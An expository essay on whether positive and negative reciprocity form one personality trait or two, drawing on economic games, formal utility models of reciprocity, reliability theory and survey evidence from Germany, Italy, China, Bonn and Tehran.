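# Positive and Negative Reciprocity: One Disposition or Two?

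## What are positive and negative reciprocity, and why might they be one trait?

Reciprocity is the tendency to treat other people as they have treated you. Positive reciprocity means responding to kind treatment by benefiting the other party, even when that requires a sacrifice. For example, if a neighbour waters your plants for two weeks, you might give up a Saturday to help her move house. Negative reciprocity means responding to unkind treatment by harming the other party or withdrawing benefits, again even when that requires a sacrifice. If a garage overcharges you, you might spend an evening writing a public complaint that will not get your money back but may lose the garage some trade.

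Economists and sociologists have often given both behaviours one name and assumed that one trait underlies them. If they are right, people differ mainly in how much they reciprocate. Some forget favours and shrug off injuries, others repay both in full, and most fall somewhere in between. If there are two traits, knowing that someone returns favours helps little in predicting whether they take revenge, and there should be many people who are grateful and forgiving and many who are ungrateful and vindictive.

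### The games

Daily life makes it hard to tell whether positive and negative reciprocity are one trait, because favours and injuries vary in size and people usually expect to meet again. Experimenters therefore use simple games played for real money, often between anonymous strangers. In most of these games, one player acts, and a second player sees that action and then chooses how to respond. Experimenters look for reciprocity in that response.

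In the trust game, the first mover receives some money and may send any part of it to the second mover. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the second mover decides how much to send back. A second mover who cares only about money sends back nothing. The gift-exchange game has the same structure but is framed as a workplace. An employer offers a wage, and the worker who accepts it chooses how hard to work. Effort costs the worker and profits the employer, and no contract ties it to the wage.

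In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to split a sum, say ten dollars. If the second player accepts, both get the proposed amounts. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A second player who wanted only money would accept a single dollar, but real people often refuse. The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala reviewed the experiments on punishment in *Reciprocity* (2012) and put the average offer in North America and western Europe at 30% to 40% of the sum, with an even split the most common. Second players turned down offers of 30% or less about half the time.

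In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. With Guala's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore gives a player more whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players choose simultaneously and only once, neither can respond to the other, so the game shows what they expect of each other and how much they care about each other, but not reciprocity. In the sequential version, the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. In the repeated version, the same two players play round after round, and each can respond to the other's last move. A player using tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated play, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

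The moonlighting game lets the second mover either reward or punish the first mover. The first mover can give the second mover money, which the experimenter multiplies, or take money away. The second mover can then send money back or pay to destroy some of the first mover's earnings.

In the public goods game with sanctions, a group of four players might each start with 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 40. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 50 and the others with 30. Players then see who contributed what and can pay to cut another player's earnings, for example by giving up one token to remove three.

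| Game | Positive reciprocity | Negative reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Sending money back after a generous transfer | Sending little or nothing back after a mean one |
| Gift exchange | Working harder for a generous wage | Slacking for a low wage |
| Ultimatum game | None (accepting a fair offer is also the profitable choice) | Rejecting a low offer |
| Prisoner's dilemma, sequential or repeated | Cooperating after the partner cooperated | Defecting after the partner defected |
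| Moonlighting game | Sending money back after a gift | Paying to destroy the earnings of a player who took money |
| Public goods game with sanctions | Contributing when others contribute | Paying to cut a free rider's earnings |

Researchers commonly measure positive reciprocity by what the second mover does in the trust game and negative reciprocity by what the second mover does in the ultimatum game, as *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* notes. The same paper distinguishes reciprocity from generosity and from a taste for equality, and this distinction matters for interpreting every row of the table. A second mover who returns money in the trust game might have given it to anybody, and one who rejects two dollars out of ten in the ultimatum game may simply dislike unequal splits, whoever caused them. To isolate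 reciprocity, an experimenter has to compare the response with what the same person does when the partner has been neither kind nor unkind.

### Withholding cooperation and costly punishment

The right-hand column of the table mixes two kinds of act. Withholding cooperation means ceasing to help a partner who defected, without paying to harm that partner. Costly punishment means paying to reduce another player's payoff. Rejecting a low offer is costly punishment, since the second mover gives up two dollars to deprive the proposer of eight.

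The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between withholding cooperation and paying to punish. A second mover who faces a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so even someone with no interest in getting even would defect. Guala describes an extended version in which a cheated player gets one more move. The defector has 3 and the victim 0, and the victim may pay 1 to take 3 away from the defector, which leaves the defector with 0 and the victim with −1. No purely selfish player would do that. But a player who expects this punishment has no reason to defect, because defecting would bring 0 and cooperating would bring 2.

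When a game is repeated, the threat of withholding cooperation can be enough to keep players cooperating. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Whoever defects first gains 1 in that round (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). If each round is followed by another with probability *w*, the expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least one when *w* is at least a half. Neither player then gains by defecting first, so even entirely selfish players can keep cooperating. Guala calls reciprocity that serves self-interest in this way weak reciprocity. It works best when the players are few, care about the future and reliably learn of defections.

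So defecting in response to a defection counts as negative reciprocity under the definition above, but it is weak evidence of a wish to punish. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover gives up 1 by cooperating after cooperation and nothing by defecting after defection, so only the cooperative response involves a sacrifice.

### What makes it a disposition

Reciprocity is a disposition, or trait, only if it is fairly stable over time, so that someone who repays trust this month also repays it next year. It must also be consistent across situations that differ in their surface details, at work as well as in the laboratory. And people must differ in how much they reciprocate. Economists find such differences in public goods games. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* describes conditional cooperators, who contribute at a cost to themselves as long as they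 expect others to contribute, and free riders, who never contribute, regardless of what they expect others to do.

One choice in one game is a sample of a person's disposition, taken at one time. Guala defends games on this ground, as instruments that turn hidden attitudes into choices an experimenter can count. He is far more doubtful that the punishment seen in laboratories sustains cooperation outside them.

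If positive and negative reciprocity are one trait, people who score high on one should score high on the other. A correlation measures how closely the two scores are related, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the scores rise together in an exact straight line, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and below 0 people who score high on one tend to score low on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation unpredicted.

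A low correlation has two possible causes, however. The traits may be distinct, or the measurements may be bad. Reliability is how far a measure agrees with itself, across its items or on repetition. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time you step on it will correlate with nothing, and that says little about weight. The standard formula from the theory of mental testing is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

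If the true correlation between positive and negative reciprocity is 0.8 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the experimenter will observe a correlation of about 0.4. With reliabilities of 0.25, she will observe about 0.2 and may wrongly conclude that she has found two traits. Measurement can also inflate the correlation. A person who tends to tick the high end of every scale, or who spends the experimenter's money freely, will score high on both kinds of reciprocity for reasons unrelated to either.

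### The case for one trait

In the classic statement of the idea, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960) proposed that every society has a norm of reciprocity, which he suspected was as universal as the incest taboo (*La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish edition of his essay "The Norm of Reciprocity"). People owe each other some things because of their roles, as a fisherman may owe fish to an inland village, but under this norm they owe each other things because of what the other has done for them. In the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of*, Hein Lodewijkx describes the norm as covering good reactions to good treatment, bad reactions to bad treatment, and legitimate penalties for those who fail to reciprocate. On this reading, gratitude and revenge are applications of one rule, and a person who has internalised it will follow it in both cases.

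Gouldner's essay, the most famous source for a single norm of reciprocity, leaves open whether that norm includes retaliation. He gave the universal norm two minimal demands, that people should help those who have helped them and should not injure them. Neither includes a duty to retaliate. He called retaliation a "negative norm", with the law of an eye for an eye as his example, and thought only research could show whether it was one aspect of the norm of reciprocity or a distinct norm that varies independently.

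The economist Ernst Fehr, working with Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and others, developed a bolder version, the hypothesis of strong reciprocity. It holds that people both reward and punish others even when they lose by it and expect no future gain, and that the two behaviors express one preference. The claim of a single preference is the important one for a theory of traits. Colin Camerer and Fehr, whom Guala quotes, include both behaviors in their definition of reciprocity, as a willingness to reward friendly acts and punish hostile ones at a net material loss. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* explains that this is considered a preference rather than a strategy because it appears in anonymous games that people play only once, where no reward can follow.

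The one-trait hypothesis is appealing partly because a single motive would explain behaviour in both the trust game and the ultimatum game. Rewarding and punishing also depend on each other. Conditional cooperators stop contributing when they see others free riding, so a few free riders can drag a group down to low contributions. Punishment keeps the free riders in check, so the two might well have evolved together. But a group would be policed equally well if some members returned kindness and others punished, so the usefulness of both behaviours to a group is no evidence that the same people do both.

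### First reasons to suspect two

Moral codes treat positive and negative reciprocity differently. Gouldner mentions the Christian teaching of turning the other cheek and the Roman ideal of clemency, which he saw as ways for a society to cope with the strain when reciprocity breaks down. Someone raised on such teaching can firmly believe both that she must repay a favour and that she must not repay an injury. Lodewijkx lists the very young, the sick and the old as exempt from gratitude, but people excuse them because they cannot repay, not because repaying would be wrong.

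Positive and negative reciprocity also involve different emotions. *Gratefully Received, Gratefully Repaid* links returning kindness to gratitude, which arises when the recipient sees good intentions behind a gift, and links punishment to anger at the transgressor. People vary in how easily they feel each emotion. The two behaviours could still reflect one trait, since a person with a keen sense of how others mean to treat her might be quick to feel both. But a common cause would have to act through both emotions, and anything that affected only one of them, such as a hot temper, would weaken the correlation between the behaviours.

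Guala objects that the two forms of strong reciprocity involve different kinds of sacrifice. The positive form is cooperating with a cooperator whom one could exploit, and the negative form is giving up some of one's own payoff to punish a defector whom one could ignore. Economic theory treats these sacrifices as identical. The second mover who returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma takes 2 when she could have had 3, and the victim who punishes drops from 0 to −1, so each gives up one unit. Psychologically, though, the second mover misses a gain while the punisher takes a loss, and people generally mind losses more than missed gains. Guala also thinks separate brain circuits may govern the two forms, though he calls the evidence contradictory and inconclusive.

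Guala adds that surveys and natural field experiments support positive reciprocity outside the laboratory, but he found almost no evidence of costly punishment in the anthropological record, apart from sexual conflict. Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist, collected 171 episodes of punishment among bushmen in Botswana and estimated that 8% had bad consequences for the punishers. Guala objects that her count includes losses such as a broken friendship, and estimates that the material losses were close to zero. When someone in a Hadza camp in East Africa is stingy, the others mostly move away from him, which simply withholds cooperation. Defenders of strong reciprocity reasonably reply that people seldom need to carry out a threat that works, so the rarity of costly punishment proves little.

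Even if Guala is right about both the psychology and the field record, he has shown only that punishing is harder or rarer than rewarding on average. Everyone could find punishing harder, and the keenest rewarders could still be the keenest punishers. Ruling that out requires measuring both responses in the same people. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* interprets the existing experiments and panel surveys as evidence of two processes that are often completely uncorrelated.

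## What would follow if one motive drove both?

Economists have turned the one-trait hypothesis into formulas that can be used to predict what an experimenter should find when measuring both responses in the same people. The main formulas come from psychological game theory, in which a player's satisfaction depends on her beliefs about the other player as well as on the money she earns. In these formulas, a single motive leads players to be kind to those who seem kind and unkind to those who seem unkind. The formulas differ mostly in how they define kindness.

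### Theories with a single motive

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, sought to model both kinds of reciprocity, along with people's tendency to do less of either as the cost rises. He asserted that the same people both help and punish. But his evidence for helping came mainly from public goods experiments and his evidence for punishing mainly from the ultimatum game, so this claim was an assumption.

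Suppose Ann and Bob are playing a game and Bob wants to judge how kind Ann is to him. He guesses what she expects him to do, and asks what her choice would then earn him. He compares that sum with an "equitable" payoff, halfway between the most and the least she could have given him, ignoring choices that waste money. Then he scales the difference:

Ann's kindness = (Bob's payoff − equitable payoff) ÷ (most she could have given him − least she could have given him).

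The "least" in the divisor does include the wasteful choices. The result lies between −1 and ½, and Bob works out his own kindness to Ann in the same way. His utility, the quantity he tries to make as large as possible, is

Bob's utility = Bob's payoff + Ann's kindness × (1 + Bob's kindness to Ann).

If Ann is kind, the last term grows as Bob treats her better. If she is unkind, it grows as he treats her worse.

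In Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where *X* sets the size of the stakes, each player gets 4*X* if both cooperate and *X* if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6*X* and the other player nothing. Suppose Bob expects Ann to cooperate and thinks she expects the same of him. She is giving him 4*X* when she could have given him nothing, so her kindness is ½. Bob's utility is 4*X* + 0.75 if he cooperates and 6*X* + 0.25 if he defects, so he cooperates if *X* is below 0.25. At higher stakes the extra money outweighs his motive to return her kindness, and he defects. If both expect defection, each sees the other as unkind and both defect at any stakes.

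Rabin's players all have the same taste for fairness, so his theory cannot describe people who differ in how much they reciprocate. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, a working paper whose journal version followed in 2004, added the missing number. They also adapted the theory to games in which one player moves after the other and can revise her opinion of him. In their formula,

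Bob's utility = Bob's payoff + *Y* × Ann's kindness × Bob's kindness to Ann.

Kindness here is an amount of money, the payoff that one player intends for the other minus the equitable payoff. *Y* is zero or positive and measures how sensitive Bob is to reciprocity. It expresses the one-trait hypothesis because the same *Y* multiplies both Ann's kindness and her unkindness, so Bob cannot have a large *Y* for favours and a small one for injuries.

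Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger worked out what this implies for second movers in two games. In their sequential prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. When Ann cooperates, Bob always cooperates if his *Y* is above 1, never if it is below 0.5, and some of the time if it is in between. When Ann defects, Bob defects whatever his *Y*, because defecting both earns him more and satisfies his resentment.

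Suppose Ann offers Bob 0.2 of a sum of 1 in the ultimatum game. The equitable payoff is 0.5, so her kindness is −0.3. If Bob rejects, he loses 0.2 and Ann loses 0.8. Her loss is worth *Y* × 0.3 × 0.8 to him, which exceeds his own loss if *Y* is above 0.83, so he is then certain to reject. If both games use the same unit of money, everyone certain to return cooperation is therefore also certain to reject the low offer.

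Defining kindness was difficult. If Ann also had a wasteful option that would end the game and cost Bob 1,000, merely cheating him would look generous by comparison, so wasteful choices do not count towards the equitable payoff. Twenty years later, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, still preferred their definition to Rabin's but revised it slightly to remove a flaw that Andrea Isoni and Robert Sugden had found.

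Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, also used a single personal weight, which they called ρ, but they had Bob compare his payoff with Ann's:

Ann's kindness = (Bob's payoff − Ann's payoff) × intention factor,

Bob's utility = Bob's payoff + ρ × Ann's kindness × the change Bob makes to Ann's payoff.

The intention factor is 1 if Ann had a real alternative, meaning that she could have treated Bob worse if she is treating him well, or better if she is treating him badly. Otherwise the factor is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. It is 0 for someone who cares only about intentions and 1 for someone who cares only about results.

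Because ρ is the same in every game, behaviour in one game predicts behaviour in another. In a gift-exchange game where the wage is 0.5, each unit of effort earns the employer 1, and effort costs the worker half its square, Falk and Fischbacher's formula gives an effort of 0.27 for a worker with a ρ of 0.4 and 0.56 for a worker with a ρ of 2. If the same workers are offered 0.2 out of 1 in an ultimatum game, the first always accepts and the second rejects about four times in five.

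*A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* makes the single motive even more explicit by representing a person's emotional state as one number, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment.

### A worked example

A simpler formula, which leaves out beliefs, shows the prediction more plainly. Let

Bob's utility = Bob's payoff + *Y* × *k* × Ann's payoff,

where *k* is Ann's kindness as Bob perceives it. To get *k*, take what Ann gave Bob, subtract half of the most she could have given him, and divide by that maximum.

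Ann offers Bob 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game, so *k* is (2 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.3. If he accepts, Ann gets 8 and his utility is 2 − 2.4*Y*. If he rejects, his utility is 0, so he rejects if *Y* is above 0.83.

In the trust game, Ann has 10 and sends it all to Bob, who receives 30. Now *k* is (30 − 15) ÷ 30 = 0.5. Each unit Bob sends back costs him 1 and adds 0.5*Y* to his utility, so he returns money if *Y* is above 2.

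So there should be only three kinds of people. Those with a *Y* below 0.83 keep the 30 and accept the low offer of 2. Those between 0.83 and 2 keep the 30 but reject the offer. Those above 2 return money and reject the offer. Nobody should be both grateful and forgiving, returning money and accepting the offer.

Other choices have thresholds of their own, and together they form a ladder:

| Bob's choice | *k* | *Y* must exceed |
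|---|---|---|
| Reject 1 out of 10 | −0.4 | 0.28 |
| Reject 2 out of 10 | −0.3 | 0.83 |
| Return money after Ann sends all 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reject 3 out of 10 | −0.2 | 2.14 |
| Return money after Ann sends 7 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Reject 4 out of 10 | −0.1 | 6.67 |

Anyone who does what one row of the table describes should also do what every row above it describes. Returning money and rejecting offers alternate down the table, so the theory does not imply that punishing is always easier than rewarding. For example, it predicts that someone with a *Y* of 3 will return money when Ann sends all 10 but will accept an offer of 4.

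In the two-weight theory, Bob has one weight for kindness and another for unkindness. He returns the money if his weight for kindness is above 2 and rejects the offer of 2 if his weight for unkindness is above 0.83. With weights of 3 and 0.5 he is grateful and forgiving, and with weights of 1 and 3 he is ungrateful and vindictive. All four combinations of choices can occur, and how common each is depends on how strongly the two weights are correlated in the population. If the two weights were equal for everyone, the theory would make the same prediction as the one-weight theory.

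### Theories that explain the same choices differently

Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) wrote a formula for the dislike of unequal splits, which economists call inequity aversion:

Bob's utility = Bob's payoff − α × (how far he is behind Ann) − β × (how far he is ahead of her).

An offer of 2 out of 10 leaves Bob 6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to him, and he rejects if α is above a third. After Ann sends him everything in the trust game, he is 30 ahead. Each unit he sends back costs him 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so he returns money if β is above a half, and stops when each has 15. Bob would do the same if a coin toss had decided Ann's moves. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, te Velde and Weber, 2014), a review of these theories, describes reciprocity under them as a by-product of people's efforts to even things out.

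Inequity aversion has two weights, α for the dislike of being behind and β for the dislike of being ahead, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α. Anyone who returns the money has a β above 1/2, and therefore an α above 1/3, which is enough to reject the low offer. The one-weight theory of reciprocity makes the same prediction. An experimenter who found no grateful and forgiving people, who return the money but accept the low offer, would have shown that some single ordering holds, but not that reciprocity explains it.

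Other experiments can separate the two explanations. One approach removes the first mover's intentions, for instance by letting a random device choose the offer. Another makes punishment useless for narrowing the gap. Falk and Fischbacher report an experiment of this kind, run with Fehr, in which cooperators in a three-person prisoner's dilemma could pay to punish a defector, but doing so did not reduce the difference between them. Inequity aversion gives cooperators no reason to punish in this case, yet 46.8% of them punished defectors. For rewards, Malmendier and colleagues point to the case in which the first mover starts out much richer. A reciprocal second mover still repays her kindness, while one who only dislikes inequality has no reason to make her richer. Neither result would show that inequality plays no part. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger left distributional motives out of their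 theory to keep it simple, and acknowledged that it cannot explain why people give money to passive strangers.

Gary Charness and Rabin (2002) treated misbehaviour as a separate matter. In the simple form of their model,

Bob's utility = (1 − *w*) × Bob's payoff + *w* × Ann's payoff.

The weight *w* takes one value when Bob is ahead of Ann and another when he is behind. It falls by a fixed amount if Ann has misbehaved, but it doesn't rise if she has been kind. In the trust game, Bob returns money if his *w* when ahead is above a half, and he would share just as readily with someone who had done nothing for him. He rejects 2 out of 10 if his *w* when behind, minus the penalty for misbehaviour, is below −1/3. Because the two choices depend on different numbers, Bob may do both, either or neither. Charness and Rabin's own experiments, as Malmendier and colleagues summarise them, showed weak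 positive reciprocity and strong "concern withdrawal", in which people stopped caring about those who had behaved badly. Charness and Rabin's model would predict this pattern, and a model with a single weight explains it less easily.

### What data would refute the one-weight theory

A low correlation between the two choices would not be enough to rule out the one-weight theory. Suppose the theory is true and that 5% of people have a *Y* below 0.83, 85% are between 0.83 and 2, and 10% are above 2. Then 95% reject the low offer and 10% return the money. The correlation between the two choices is only about 0.08, although one number determines both. Nearly everyone rejects the offer, so rejecting it barely helps predict who returns the money. If 40% were in the lowest group and 30% in each of the others, the correlation would be about 0.53.

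A better test is to count the people who appear both grateful and forgiving, a group that should be empty. If a tenth of all choices are slips, about 7% of people in the population split 40, 30 and 30 will appear to belong to it. If the two choices were unrelated but each was as common overall as before, about 14% would. The experimenter therefore needs a large sample and an estimate of how reliable the choices are. If grateful and forgiving people were about as common as unrelated choices would produce, and they made the same choices again a month later, the theory with these thresholds would be wrong.

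A defender of the single motive could then change the thresholds in several ways. One is to change the curvature of the formula, that is, how quickly an extra unit of money loses its value. The linear version is too crude, since it has Bob return either nothing or all 30. Suppose instead that he values his own money by its square root, so that giving up a unit hurts less when he holds 30 than when he holds 2. The threshold for returning money then falls to 0.18 and the threshold for rejecting the offer to 0.59. If Bob's *Y* is 0.25, he sends back 14 of the 30 and accepts the 2.

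But this explanation also implies that nobody is both ungrateful and vindictive. If people differ only in *Y*, and a higher *Y* makes both responses more likely, then anyone who shows the response with the higher threshold must also show the other. The one-weight theory can therefore explain many people who are grateful and forgiving, or many who are ungrateful and vindictive, but not many of both in the same pair of games, unless people also differ in something else.

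People may well differ in the reference point from which they judge kindness. Suppose Bob thinks Ann owes him only 30% of what she could give, rather than half. An offer of 2 is then barely unkind, with a *k* of −0.1, and he rejects it only if *Y* is above 2.5. Her sending him everything is kinder than before, with a *k* of 0.7, and he returns money if *Y* is above 1.43. The order of the two thresholds flips once his standard falls below 36%. Someone with low standards rewards more readily and punishes less readily, so differences in standards push the correlation between rewarding and punishing below zero, while differences in *Y* push it above, and the two effects could cancel out. That is probably the best answer a defender of the single-motive view has to experiments that find no correlation.

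One can also check this answer by asking people how kind an act seems to them. Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to rate ways another person might divide 10 francs with them, from −100 for the most unkind to +100 for the most kind. The average rating was −72 for an offer of 2 francs, −23 for 4, +29 for an equal split and +62 for 8. The average student's standard therefore lies between 4 and 5 francs, too high to flip the order. Some students may have had much lower standards, though, and none of them played either game for money in the survey.

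Someone who defends a single motive can also point to beliefs, since two people with the same *Y* can behave differently if their beliefs differ. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, people with a *Y* between 0.5 and 0.83 may either accept or reject the offer of 0.2 out of 1, depending on what they think the proposer expected. If Bob thinks Ann expected him to refuse, then she meant him to end up with nothing, which is unkinder than meaning him to have 0.2, and so he refuses. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* describes a test of the theory that measured players' beliefs and choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. About 80% of first movers in each game chose what was best for their own payoff, best for a reciprocator, or both, and most of the rest were kinder than the theory allows. This standard is lenient, since a completely selfish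 player meets it. Choices that fit the theory in each game may also require different values of *Y*.

The last adjustment adds a baseline concern for Ann, which Bob has even when she has been neither kind nor unkind. The term *Y* × *k* in the worked example becomes 0.4 + *Y* × *k*. Bob now returns the money if *Y* is above 1.2, but rejects the offer of 2 only if *Y* is above 2.17. General goodwill makes people more willing to reward and less willing to punish, so it also lowers the correlation. In David Levine's model (1998), which Malmendier and colleagues describe, the weight that people put on another's payoff similarly depends on their own altruism as well as on the other person's.

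A single weight can fit any pattern of choices if people may each have their own standard of kindness, beliefs and baseline. To test a single-weight model, an experimenter has to measure those three things separately, by asking people how kind an act seemed and what they think the other player expected, and by observing how they treat a partner who has not yet done anything to them.

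## How do surveys measure the two, and do the answers go together?

A questionnaire can reach twenty thousand people, while laboratory games reach a few hundred at a time, mostly students. Each respondent can answer questions about both favours and injuries within the same minute. Surveys therefore give the largest samples for checking whether the two kinds of reciprocity go together. But respondents only describe themselves, and they lose nothing by being inaccurate.

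### The original questionnaire

Perugini, Gallucci and colleagues (2002), in *The personal norm of reciprocity*, treated reciprocity as a norm that people internalise to different degrees, and wrote a questionnaire to measure how far each person has internalised it. The questionnaire has 27 statements, nine each for positive reciprocity, negative reciprocity and "belief in reciprocity", and respondents rate how true each one is of them from 1 to 7. They tested it on 951 people in Britain and Italy.

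The positive statements include feeling committed to repay a favour, doing a boring job in return for earlier help, and sharing the winnings from a bet with whoever suggested the horse. Most of the negative statements describe retaliation, such as taking revenge for a serious wrong or offending someone who has been offensive. At least one describes withholding cooperation by refusing a favour to somebody who has behaved badly. The belief statements are about what other people will do, for example that anyone you treat badly will look for revenge.

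Perugini and colleagues also compared the scores with behaviour. Positive and negative reciprocators acted differently depending on whether the other person had behaved well or badly, and on whether the reciprocators could reward or punish.

The belief subscale comes closest to Gouldner's idea of a single norm, since someone who believes that people generally get repaid in kind should repay both kindness and injury. Zhang and Zhang (2012), in *Belief in Reciprocity in a Chinese Sample*, compared their own 204 students with the original English and Italian samples. Among English students, belief correlated about equally with positive reciprocity (0.43) and negative reciprocity (0.41). The corresponding correlations were 0.15 and 0.44 among Italian students, and about zero and 0.57 among Chinese students. Only the English results look consistent with a single norm, and even they don't settle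 the matter, because two scores that each correlate at about 0.4 with a third can have any correlation with each other from roughly −0.65 to almost 1.

Two of the negative statements come close to stating the one-trait hypothesis. One describes a person who is kind to those who behave well and otherwise plays tit-for-tat, and the other describes a person whose treatment of people depends on how they treat her. Zhang and Zhang ran a factor analysis, which sorts statements into groups whose answers rise and fall together and gives each statement a "loading", a number for how strongly it goes with each group. The tit-for-tat statement had a loading of 0.59 on the group with the revenge statements and 0.01 on the group with the gratitude statements. The other statement's loadings were 0.57 and 0.17. In this sample, at least, people who called themselves reciprocators in general were mostly the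 ones who also said they would retaliate.

### Six questions for a national panel

The German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) is a representative survey that interviews the same households over many years. It also covers income, health and work, so twenty-seven statements were too many. According to the SOEP Companion, the panel's online documentation, researchers first kept nine, the three with the highest loadings from each subscale. In a 2004 trial, the belief statements merged with the other two groups instead of forming their own, so the researchers dropped them. The remaining six went into the main survey in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020.

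| Statement, in paraphrase | Average in 2005 | Average in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| I am prepared to return a favour | 6.45 | 6.42 |
| I go out of my way to help someone who was kind to me | 5.90 | 5.97 |
| I will bear personal costs to help someone who helped me | 5.28 | 5.57 |
| I take revenge for a serious wrong as soon as I can, at any cost | 3.21 | 2.57 |
| If someone puts me in a difficult position, I do the same to them | 2.88 | 2.30 |
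| If someone offends me, I offend them back | 3.24 | 2.72 |

Choosing the statements with the highest loadings could exaggerate the gap between the two traits, because it drops statements that belong partly to both. This probably had little effect here, because when Zhang and Zhang analysed all 18 positive and negative statements, they again found two groups, and no statement had a loading above 0.19 on the group it didn't belong to.

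The first large analysis of the German answers was *Success and Prevalence of Homo Reciprocans*, a working paper by Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2006). Of the 21,105 people in the 2005 wave, 20,774 answered all six questions. For each positive statement, fewer than 5% said it did not apply to them at all. More than 60% agreed completely that they would return a favour, but only about 35% agreed completely that they would go out of their way, and 22% that they would bear personal costs. Answers to the negative statements were more spread out. For each one, about half the respondents chose between 3 and 5, and about 10% chose 6 or 7.

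The two averages, 5.9 for the positive statements and 3.1 for the negative ones, are not evidence that Germans are more grateful than vengeful. The mildest positive statement requires very little, while one of the negative statements requires revenge whatever the cost. The negative statements also leave out the most common response to bad treatment, which is to quietly stop helping. A woman who did only that to a colleague who cheated her could truthfully answer 1 to all three.

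Between 2005 and 2020 the average negative score fell from 3.1 to 2.5, while the average positive score rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.0. If one trait produced both scores, they should have moved together. But the number of respondents grew by more than 40% over the same period, so some of the change may come from new respondents rather than from changes in individuals.

### How steady are the answers?

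Cronbach's alpha estimates a scale's reliability from a single sitting, and it is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. In 2005 it was 0.64 for the three positive statements and 0.83 for the three negative ones, and it stayed close to those values in the later main waves.

Asking the same people the same questions again is a harsher test, because it also exposes passing moods and careless answers. In 2005, 158 people answered a second time, 30 to 49 days after the first. The correlation between their first and second scores was 0.42 for positive reciprocity and 0.64 for negative reciprocity. So more than half of the variation in positive scores was not stable even over a few weeks, which is poor for something meant to be a lasting trait.

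Part of the trouble is that nearly everyone gives high positive answers. If most people choose 6 or 7, a small change of mood is enough to reorder them. The other part is that the scale is short. When statements are about equally related to one another,

alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* the average correlation between any two of them. An alpha of 0.64 with three statements implies an *r* of about 0.37, and nine statements with the same *r* would have an alpha of 0.84. That is close to what Brunell, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *A New Measure of Interpersonal Exploitativeness*, got when they gave the original subscales to 228 American psychology students: 0.86 for positive reciprocity and 0.90 for negative. Zhang and Zhang got 0.75 and 0.82. When 136 of their students answered again after three weeks, the correlations were 0.70 and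 0.81. The full questionnaire is therefore a much better instrument than the German six questions, but nobody has given it to twenty thousand people.

### Do the answers predict what people do?

A scale can be reliable and still measure only how people like to see themselves. Armin Falk, co-author with Fischbacher of the theory of reciprocity with the weight ρ, and several colleagues looked for questions that predict choices made for real money. They brought about 400 students to the laboratory in Bonn for two sessions a week apart. For each preference, a student answered the questions in one session and played the paid game in the other. They kept the questions that best predicted the choices and called the result the Preference Survey Module.

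For positive reciprocity they kept two questions. In one, the respondent imagines being the second mover in a trust game and states how much she would send back. In the other, she imagines that a stranger drives her to her destination when she is lost in an unfamiliar city, and she chooses how expensive a thank-you present to give. For negative reciprocity they kept the lowest offer she would accept in an imaginary ultimatum game and her own description of how willing she is to punish unfair behaviour even when that is costly.

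The Global Preferences Survey grew out of this module and covers representative samples in more than 70 countries. Its positive questions are about the thank-you present and the respondent's willingness to return a favour. Its negative questions are about revenge for a serious wrong and willingness to punish unfair behaviour, once when the respondent is the victim and once when somebody else is. It has no imaginary games for reciprocity, so most of its reciprocity data are self-descriptions, much like the German panel's.

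Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023), in *The Preference Survey Module*, repeated the Bonn study with 102 students in Tehran. They measured positive reciprocity by how much second movers sent back in the trust game. They measured negative reciprocity by averaging the lowest offer a player would accept in the ultimatum game and the amount a player who had cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma paid to punish a partner who had defected. The table shows the correlation between each question and the matching behaviour.

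| Question | Bonn | Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary trust game: amount sent back | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Thank-you present for the driver | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to return a favour | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Imaginary ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Willingness to punish unfair behaviour at a cost | 0.16 | −0.02 |

With 102 people, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and in Tehran only the correlation for the imaginary trust game is that large. Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel had found something similar among about 100 people from low-income households in Kenya. According to Kosfeld and Sharafi's summary of that study, imaginary games were generally good predictors of paid choices, but self-descriptions were not.

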